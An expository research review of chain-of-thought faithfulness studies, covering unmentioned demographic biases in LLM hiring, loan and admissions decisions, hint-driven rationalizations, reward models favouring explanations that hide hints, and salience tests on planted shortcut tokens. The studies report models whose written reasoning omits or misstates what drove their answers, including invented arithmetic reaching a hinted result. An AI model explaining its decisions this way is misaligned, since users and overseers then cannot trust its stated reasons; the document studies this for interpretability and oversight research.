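In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for what they call unverbalized biases, factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its chain-of-thought rarely cites as a reason. They use "bias" descriptively, without implying that a factor is unfair. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

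### From a guess to a test

The procedure first sorts each dataset into ten groups of similar applications. OpenAI's o3 reads three applications from each group and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader, such as gender or tone. o3 doesn't see the tested model's answers. For each factor, it writes one instruction for making the factor more prominent and one for removing or reversing it.

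GPT-4.1-mini follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. For gender, it might change "Neil" to "Neila" or "He/him" to "She/her". Rewriting applications this way extends the word-insertion test to factors that a text can express in many ways. GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 pairs per factor on whether anything else relevant has changed. A factor is kept only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5 out of 5.

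Next, the tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the procedure drops that factor. For the remaining factors, the tested model decides on both versions of about 200 applications, and on more at each later stage. GPT-5-mini reads the reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If the tested model cites the factor in more than 30% of these cases, the procedure drops that factor too. Merely repeating a detail from the application doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

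The last step is McNemar's test, which checks whether the flips lean in one direction. With b for the flips that favour one version and c for those that favour the other,

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 6.0 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority ethnicity, or about 89 extra approvals over 1,490 applications. The reported p-value implies that about 150 decisions flipped, roughly 120 in favour of minority applicants and 30 against, so z is 90 / √150, or about 7.3.

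Some flips in the other direction are expected, because the models' answers vary randomly and each model judged each version only once. After the same kind of correction for multiple tests that Gardner and colleagues used, the significance threshold for each factor was between 0.0003 and 0.0016.

### The same facts, framed in opposite ways

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and gave the applicant's high debt relative to income as the reason. It approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt ratio. Neither response mentioned religion. Across the whole test, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

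Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, since lenders weigh debt against creditworthiness. A reader would need to see both to notice that the model had applied different standards to the same figures.

In another pair, from the test of ethnicity, the applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan.

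"Unmentioned" here means mostly unmentioned. QwQ-32B invited candidates to interview 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, and it cited the language in 11.8% of the cases where the decision flipped. The pair Arcuschin and colleagues use as an illustration is one of the exceptions, because the model lists "bilingualism" among its reasons for accepting the candidate.

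### What the models left out

The table lists the unmentioned factors that passed every step. Where several models or several ways of editing a factor produced a result, the table gives the range.

| Task | What the models favoured | Models | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidates | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black candidates | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
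| Loans | Female applicants | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicants | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority applicants | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Many of the 52 results are near-duplicates. For instance, GPT-4.1's preference for women in hiring counts three times because o3 proposed several ways to vary gender. All the gender results favour women, and all the race and ethnicity results favour minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this.

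The models cited many more factors than they left out. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, the procedure reported 49 unmentioned factors. It dropped 875 because the models cited them in their ordinary reasoning and 679 more because the models cited them in flipped cases. Some of the cited factors had much larger effects than any in the table. Living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20 points in one test. Good English raised it by 21.5 points in a hiring test, and the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning.

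It is unclear how many of the 679 factors had a significant effect. Arcuschin and colleagues call them significant, but their procedure removes cited factors before the significance test. They report 99 significant factors for QwQ-32B's loan decisions, 96 of which they excluded because the model cited them. But 99 is also the number of factors left after the first filter, and another of their tables lists 25 of these as not significant. In that table, the model cited 71 factors in flipped cases and left three significant ones unmentioned. So the figures don't show that QwQ disclosed 97% of the factors that influenced it.

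The same problem probably affects their comparison of QwQ, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model built on the same base. They report that both models cited about 97% of the significant factors in their decisions. A safer conclusion is that each model had three unmentioned factors in loan decisions, so reasoning training did not reduce the number.

Grok's responses were the most open about demographic factors. Of 30 factors that at least one other model left unmentioned, only three were also unmentioned for Grok. Of the other 27, Grok's responses cited ten, and 17 had no significant effect on its decisions. In admissions, 67.5% of Grok's ordinary responses cited race, compared with 6.0% of GPT-4.1's. But some of Grok's mentions were dismissals. One loan decision described demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

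### How firm the results are

The average effect was 3.4 points, or 34 decisions in every 1,000. Larger effects may be missing from the results because models are more likely to cite the factors behind them. For 17 of the 52 results, the 95% interval includes zero even though the result passed a strict test. This can happen because the intervals are calculated as if the two versions were unrelated samples, while McNemar's test accounts for the pairing and is therefore more sensitive.

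#### The 30% threshold

A model could mention a factor every time it affected a decision, and the procedure could still count that factor as unmentioned. In a test of 1,290 applications, Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted female applicants 4.3 points more often. The reported figures imply about 200 flips, with about 55 more in favour of women than against them. If gender caused only those 55 and the rest were random, a model that cited gender in exactly those cases would cite it in about 27% of flips, which is below the threshold.

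Gemini's actual rate was 10.9%, or about 22 flips. Even if all 22 were among the 55, the model would have failed to mention gender in most of the decisions that gender changed. The result therefore holds, but the threshold would be easier to interpret if it depended on how many flips the factor caused.

The exact threshold matters relatively little. In 55.5% of the 1,185 combinations of model and factor with flipped decisions, the model cited the factor in more than half of the flips. In 25.3%, it cited the factor in at most a tenth of them. Only 8.2% of combinations had citation rates between 20% and 40%.

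GPT-5-mini's judgements of what counted as a citation matched the human labels in 84 of 100 cases. When it erred, it more often reported a mention that wasn't there than missed a real one. False mentions would hide real results rather than create false ones. In another check, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour a factor, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

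#### The quality of the edits

The quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors, including 65% of those for hiring. For example, GPT-4.1-mini shortened résumés by deleting accomplishments, so a preference for the longer version might have reflected the candidate's accomplishments rather than the résumé's length. When it varied the prestige of a candidate's university, it sometimes also changed the degree, from a Harvard bachelor's to an associate degree from a community college.

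Some of the remaining edits also changed more than they should have. In the published example for formal tone, an applicant wants a loan for a vacation. He wants to "just relax and have some great times" in the casual version and to take a "much-needed" break with his family in the formal one. Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and criticised the purpose of the loan. It may have been responding to the tone, but the formal version also gave a better reason for the trip.

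### Comparing effects with explanations

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a model's explanations reflect the influence of every factor, or "concept", in a question, without setting a threshold. GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question and edits them one at a time, removing a concept or swapping it between two people. The tested model then answers each version 50 times, reasoning before each answer.

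A concept's causal effect is the change in the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ p(answer | edited) × log [ p(answer | edited) / p(answer | original) ].

If there are several edits, the effect is the average over them. In an introductory example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The effect of the swap is

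0.70 × log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42,

using natural logarithms. None of the explanations cited gender. They cited traits, skills and age, and the one printed for the second version argued that the older candidate's experience was an advantage.

The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between these two quantities across all the concepts in a question. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

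| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation is −0.50, because the explanations always cited a concept with almost no effect and never cited the one that mattered. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also draws on the other questions, since three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate.

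A model can get a fairly high score even when its explanations usually omit a factor that affected its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because its explanations cited what the men were doing, which affected its answers. But wealth had an effect of 0.28, and only 2% of the explanations cited it.

The next table shows the average scores on 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ contains questions about social stereotypes, most of them too ambiguous to have a right answer, and MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams.

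| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest model, scored highest on both, but the ranking is uncertain. On BBQ, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. On five BBQ questions with a clear answer in the text, all three models scored 0.95. Asking the models to avoid stereotypes didn't help. GPT-3.5's score fell to 0.61, and the other two models' scores barely changed.

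On BBQ, the explanations omitted two influences on the models' answers. One was social bias, as in the nursing example, and the other was caution about sensitive topics. On the bake-sale question, all three models almost always answered "undetermined". When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. The GPT models had explained their original answers by saying that the question was ambiguous, but it was just as ambiguous without that information.

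Both studies depend on edits by a language model, and Matton and colleagues found errors in 6% of the edited BBQ questions they sampled and 10% of the edited MedQA questions. Redundant information is also a problem. Deleting the statement that a patient was anorexic hardly changed the answers, perhaps because the details that she refused meals and believed she was fat remained in the question.

The two methods can also give different results for the same factor. If a model favoured women for some jobs and men for others, the flips could cancel out in McNemar's test, but the effects would add up in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

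### Where these factors come from

The models in these two studies had not been fine-tuned on past loan or hiring decisions, so their preferences must come from pretraining or later general training. Annotation artifacts, by contrast, come from the labels of one dataset. The prompt also affects whether the models' preferences appear.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that bias depended on the prompt, using résumés that Arcuschin and colleagues later adopted. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. When the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points. Models also inferred race from membership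 of a college's alumni network, and their reasoning didn't reveal the resulting bias.

The direction of the bias depends on the setting too. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models résumés for jobs in Singapore. The résumés had no names, but they listed languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested ethnicity and gender. The models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not consistently reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

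These decisions also have no correct label to show that a model has gone wrong. If a model calls "Nobody was in the hall" a contradiction when the hall is empty, its answer is wrong whatever its reasons. A loan application may have no single right answer, so researchers can show only that the model treats two versions of it differently. Whether the difference is justified depends on the task. Good English may be a fair requirement for a job that involves writing to clients, but it is harder to justify as a reason to approve a loan when the applicant's finances are the same in both versions.

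An unmentioned factor can even be a good reason. One MedQA question asked for the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old with an eating disorder who had collapsed. The detail that she was alert and oriented had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), and without it the model usually switched from cognitive behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Alertness may well be a sound reason to keep a patient out of hospital, but none of the explanations mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

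## Why a cue can decide the label and stay out of the reasoning

Only about 17% of explanations mentioned the trigger word that had decided a film review's label, and explanations for loan decisions that depended on an applicant's religion rarely mentioned religion. There are several possible reasons. The model may select a label first and then write an argument for it, or the cue may bias the argument itself. The model may be unable to state an association it learned in training. Or it may have learned to write justifications from people, who don't justify labels by pointing to trigger words. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same answer.

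### The label comes first

The idea that a model's reasoning justifies an answer it has already reached goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 with changes to the prompt, such as reordering the options in its worked examples so that the answer was always (A). When such biases pointed to wrong answers, the models often gave those answers and wrote reasoning that supported them, without mentioning the bias. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 difficult tasks. On questions about social stereotypes, the models gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds. The experiments show that the stated reasons left out a real influence, but they don't show when the models' answers became fixed.

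Cox and colleagues provide better evidence about timing, because their probes could often predict the answer before the reasoning began. They also tested whether the pattern the probes had found affects the answer, by adding it to the model's internal activations while the model was writing. This changed answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. One model supported its new answer with the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other responses stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them, which suggests that the conclusion came from somewhere else. But the researchers kept adding the pattern until the model had given its answer, so the pattern may have affected the answer directly and not through an early commitment.

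In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from unfinished reasoning traces. They trained a probe on the model's activations, forced the model to answer after cutting the trace short, and had a second language model judge whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the second model could tell the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The difference between the probe's and the second model's rates of improvement was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.44 on MMLU and 0.23 on GPQA-Diamond for GPT-OSS.

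Sentiment classification and NLI are probably closer to MMLU in this respect, because a capable model can usually label a short text without written reasoning. But an early answer doesn't necessarily come from a shortcut, since a model that correctly processes the meaning of "The hall was full of dancers" may also reach the contradiction label before it writes any reasoning.

There is also direct evidence that early answers don't explain every omission. If a hint had fixed the answer in advance, the model's confidence in that answer should start high and barely change during the reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured confidence after each step of reasoning that followed a hint. Small models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces often became more confident in the hinted answer as they wrote, even when they never mentioned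 the hint. Models trained to reason with rewards, such as QwQ-32B, showed high and steady confidence even when they did mention it. So a model can leave a cue out of reasoning that changes its answer, or mention the cue after settling on its answer.

How much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the kind of model. On questions without hints, the imitating models changed their initial answer after reasoning in 65% of cases, while the reward-trained models and ordinary instruction-tuned models each did so in about a quarter of cases.

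### The cue biases the argument

Reasoning that is biased toward an answer can look exactly like reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, it answered yes 25 times out of 25 in one order and 23 out of 25 in the other. It could not reliably produce the release date of one of the films, and gave different dates for it. Across ten models, between 3% and 20% of the pairs showed this kind of inconsistency, even though the prompts contained no planted cue.

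The researchers think that the models mostly leaned towards yes or no first and then adjusted the facts to fit, partly because probes could detect some of the bias before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls. In that case the reasoning would have produced the answer, but from a biased selection of facts.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hint biases a model's answer through the text of its reasoning. They used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the beginning of that trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue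 it 100 times, then repeated the process with progressively longer excerpts, adding one sentence at a time.

When Macar and colleagues pasted part of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for it. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. They call this "nudged reasoning". A reader who looks for one false statement may find none, because the bias consists of many small choices about which facts to recall and when to stop checking.

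Zaman and Srivastava divided the influence of a hint into two parts. Let x be the prompt without the hint and t the reasoning that the model writes for it, and let x′ and t′ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning written for that. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x′, t) − p(x, t)

indirect effect = p(x, t′) − p(x, t),

averaged over questions. Suppose that p is 0.05 with neither the hint nor the hinted reasoning. It rises to 0.20 when only the hint is present and to 0.35 when only the hinted reasoning is. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.30.

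They calculated the direct and indirect effects for three small models, using reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for every model and task, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint was an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, but generally smaller when black squares marked the correct options in the examples and the suggested answer in the new question.

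A weakness of both experiments is that the answer often appears near the end of the reasoning, and a model given that text will tend to repeat the answer, however the original model reached it. This could inflate the indirect effect, but it doesn't easily explain the gradual rise that Macar and colleagues saw earlier in the traces.

They found a similar pattern in hiring. Qwen3-8B evaluated résumés that differed only in a name suggesting the candidate's gender and ethnicity. On average, differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning, such as remarks that a candidate was overqualified, accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The 77.5% comes from a regression, so an early leaning towards one decision could have produced both the sentences and the decision.

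The same transplant would work for an annotation artifact. Researchers could take the reasoning a model wrote for "Nobody was in the hall", replace any mention of "nobody" with the neutral wording, and paste the edited reasoning into a prompt with "The hall was unoccupied". If the model still answered contradiction, the word would be affecting the label through the reasoning. If the answer changed to entailment, the word had probably affected the label directly.

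### The prompt doesn't state the association

A hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" puts both the cue and the answer it favours in the prompt. The word "nobody" is also in the prompt, but nothing there links it to contradiction. That link is in the model's weights, so the model would have to supply it rather than copy it from the prompt.

Models have become better at mentioning hints in the prompt. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a professor's opinion in 59% of the cases where it switched to the suggested answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. Young later reported rates between 70% and 83% for 12 open reasoning models and several types of hint. These rates may not apply to associations learned in training, because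 the most explicit hints already contain almost all the wording a model needs to mention them.

The explanations models gave for trigger words fit this account. When models did mention "random", they made up a meaning for it, as one might expect if the word was in their input but they had no access to the rule behind it. The account also fits the fine-tuned GPT-3 that followed simple rules but could not state them.

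Other evidence suggests that visibility in the prompt doesn't determine whether a model reports a cue. Fine-tuned models have reported preferences that no prompt contained, at least when researchers asked about each factor by name. Models also often fail to mention cues that are visible. Reasoning models described the influence of the black squares in only 17% to 35% of cases, and none of the models that Chua and Evans tested reliably admitted to changing an answer because a user had asked "Are you sure?". In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, explanations almost never mentioned an answer in the metadata, although it was as visible as any other text.

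Research papers about SNLI have discussed negation words for years, so a current NLI model's training data probably included the fact that these words often go with contradiction. The model could still have no information about whether that association produced the label it just gave.

### Learning what a justification looks like

People justify an NLI label by comparing the two sentences. An annotator for e-SNLI might write that an empty hall has nobody in it, but would have no reason to add that "nobody" is common in contradictions, since the word's frequency doesn't make any label correct. A model trained on such explanations learns to write the same kind. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) therefore treats both human explanations and those of models trained on them as rationalizations, which may convince people that a prediction is right but shouldn't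 be used to explain the model.

Training on human preferences could strengthen this habit. Developers often train models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people would like them. Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the reward model and had it compare responses that had reached the same answer by following a hint. GPT-4o strongly preferred the responses that didn't mention the hint's influence.

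GPT-4o only stood in for companies' reward models, which are not public. The preference may also have had little to do with honesty. A response that reaches one answer and then defers to a professor looks like worse reasoning than one that argues consistently for the professor's answer.

Preference training can't be the only cause. In the study with reversed questions, Arcuschin and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, a base model trained only to predict text. It was inconsistent on 15.6% of the pairs, compared with 12.4% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The comparison is imperfect because the base model needed worked examples in its prompt, which the researchers took from the Instruct model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tracked versions of Olmo 3 saved at different points, and the results suggest that explanations may become more faithful later in training. The habit could still come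 from pretraining, since base models also learn from human arguments.

### How unfaithful steps can emerge from training

Reasoning can come apart from the answer even when the training data contain no human arguments. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained tiny three-layer language models on arithmetic alone. Each of the two million training examples contained a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as

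2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The answer is 96 because the arithmetic is modulo 97, which turns −1 into 96. The researchers then added noise by replacing a number in some problems, and the first number in some steps, with a random one. They left the answers unchanged.

A model trained on these examples can calculate the answer from the step, or ignore the step and use the problem directly. To find out which, the researchers replaced the number in the step with a random one. They measured the non-flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's most likely answer stayed the same. The rate is near 0 for a model that uses the step and 1 for a model that ignores it.

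With clean data, the models used the step, although ignoring it would have worked just as well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since answering from the step takes one operation and answering from the problem alone takes two. On harder problems, the models kept using the steps at higher noise levels. But once the noise in the steps passed a threshold, the non-flip rate rose sharply.

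In one run, with noise in 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps, the model first learned to use the step and got about 90% of the answers right, roughly the most that such steps allow. With further training, it became less certain for a time when the problem and the step disagreed, then switched to using the problem and reached about 99%. It still wrote a step each time, but the step no longer affected the answer.

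Something similar could happen in text classification if the written reasons in a model's training data predict the labels less reliably than the input does. Training will then favour predicting the label directly from the input, while the model continues to write the usual kind of reasons. The preference for simple rules might even make this worse, because looking for "nobody" is simpler than comparing two sentences, whereas in the arithmetic task the step was simpler than the problem. This is a large extrapolation from three-layer models and a single step of arithmetic, and even there the timing of the switch varied from run to run.

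#### Adding a shortcut

In another experiment, the problems had the form (a − b) × c, the step was d × c, and the arithmetic was modulo 38. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. Wang and colleagues also treated c = 2 and c = 19 as shortcuts. On problems with these three values, the models' answers depended less on the step than on the full test set, and the models more often got the right answer after a wrong step. One sentence in the paper reports the opposite direction for the non-flip rate, but the figure's caption and the other measures agree with each other. The researchers concluded that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful.

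Much of this difference is built into the arithmetic, however. If c is 0, changing d can't change the answer, even for a model that relies entirely on the step. If c is 19, the answer depends only on whether d is odd or even, so a random replacement leaves it the same half the time. If c is 2, a random replacement leaves it the same one time in 19. If the three values are equally common, a model that always used the step correctly would have a non-flip rate of

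(1 + 1/2 + 1/19) / 3 = 0.52

on the shortcut problems, compared with about 0.08 on the full set. A better test would use bias-conflicting examples, in which the value of c suggests one answer and the calculation gives another. When c is 0, there are none.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A neural network carries out many calculations in parallel, and a written explanation compresses them into a few sentences, so it always leaves something out. An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may therefore be incomplete without misrepresenting the rest of the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defends the more sceptical view that Zaman and Srivastava criticise.

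Zaman and Srivastava tested three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention it, but some of these explanations passed other tests of faithfulness. When the hint was a professor's opinion, replacing Llama 3.2 3B's reasoning with an ellipsis changed its answer in roughly 20% to 40% of the cases where the explanation didn't mention the hint. Making this model unlearn a single reasoning step changed its answer in at least half of the cases they could examine.

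These tests measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning or on the knowledge behind it, which is closer to causal faithfulness than to explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning biased by a hint can pass them and still mislead a reader about why the model chose its answer.

#### Sampling more explanations

The researchers also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. Suppose that n of a model's sampled responses to a question switch to the hinted answer, and m of these mention the hint. Then

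faithful@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question. With the professor's opinion, the score for Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, the scores hardly rose. The researchers interpret a rising score as a sign of incompleteness and a flat one as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

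But the score rises with k whenever the model has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each explanation mentions it with probability p, at least one of 16 will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. For p = 0.13 this is 0.89, so a model that omits the hint 87% of the time would score about as high as Gemma did. The result shows that Gemma can mention the hint, but sampling more explanations doesn't make any single one more complete, and a user normally reads only one.

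#### When one word decides the label

The objection is more convincing when many factors contribute to a decision. If a loan decision depends on twenty details, an explanation that gives the five most important ones can be accurate and useful. But if a trigger alone makes a model label a negative film review positive, an explanation that omits it leaves out the only factor that determined the label.

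Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation is detailed enough if an observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction. Even an invented reason can meet this standard on the original review. Someone who reads in the explanation that the film is "impactful and thought-provoking" will correctly guess that the model answered "positive", but will wrongly expect the same answer once the trigger is removed.

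Some explanations also contain false statements, which incompleteness can't account for. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4, and the model made up arithmetic that led to 4. Any explanation concluding that "Nobody was in the hall" contradicts "The hall was empty" must also contain an error.

The hardest case is the hall full of dancers, where a model that relies on "nobody" can give a true and relevant reason for the correct label. The explanation is incomplete if the word and a comparison of the sentences both contributed to the label. If the word alone decided the label, the explanation describes a comparison that played no part.

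### What explanations predict on average

Explanations can also be useful without naming every cue, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found when other models used them to predict a model's behaviour. Its main score, based on five predictor models, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The gain was between 11% and 37% for the 18 models in the study. Most of the 7,000 pairs of questions came from real records, such as those of patients or employees, that differed in at most two features.

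The gain was also 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with a model's own explanations than with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The difference is small, but it suggests that models have some information about their decisions that an outsider lacks, which weakens the idea that they have nothing to report.

In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues give a practical reason for this approach. The newest models rarely follow planted hints, so hint tests no longer measure much, and Anthropic stopped using one with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

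The averages include some very misleading explanations. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The gain also varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas like this one to 43% on diabetes diagnosis.

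Deliberate concealment of social bias doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. In the income-prediction task, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age.

This measure could completely miss a rare cue. Suppose that a word like "nobody" decides the label in 2% of examples and that the explanations always mislead the predictors in those examples. If the predictors are right 81.6% of the time on the other 98%, their overall accuracy is still 80%, and the gain over a 70% baseline is still 33%. The records in the study also differed in facts such as a patient's age, not in the wording of the same fact, so the study couldn't show whether a model responds differently to "nobody was in the hall" and "the hall was unoccupied".

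## Other ways to expose a shortcut, and training models to disclose it

A model's reasoning may leave out the word that decided the label. One candidate for finding shortcuts without depending on the model to mention them is input salience, which scores each word in an input by its influence on the label. The alternative is to train models to mention the cues they use.

### Whether salience finds a planted shortcut

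Salience methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four of them to the same film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score.

Three of the methods use gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, x, and the gradient g of each number measures how much the output would change if that number changed slightly. Two of the methods combine the gradients for a word as follows:

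gradient (L2) = √( Σ g² )

gradient × input = Σ g × x.

For example, if a word were represented by only two numbers, both equal to 1, with gradients of 3 and −3, its L2 score would be about 4.2 but its gradient × input score would be 0, so one method could rank it first and the other last. The third method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real one. The fourth, LIME, hides random sets of words, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to estimate each word's effect.

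To find out which method to trust, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They inserted made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1" into some of the examples and set the labels of those examples by the tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, the token determined the label only if a second inserted token was also present. In a third, both "#0" and "#1" were present and the label depended on which came first. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. For instance, classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which no word is enough by itself.

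They then checked that the models used the shortcut. On test examples whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens were therefore the most important, and a good salience method should rank them at the top. Precision is the share of planted tokens that the method ranks at the top. If a shortcut has two tokens and a method always finds one but misses the other, its precision is 0.5.

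The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Integrated gradients and LIME have several settings, and the table shows results for one that performed well with each model.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
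| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

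The L2 gradient was almost perfect on BERT but poor on the LSTM, while gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Averaging BERT's gradients instead of taking the L2 score reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative values cancelled out. A method that has worked on one model may therefore fail on another, so it makes sense for developers to repeat the planting test on their own model before relying on it. Each result comes from a single training run, and both models are very different from current LLMs.

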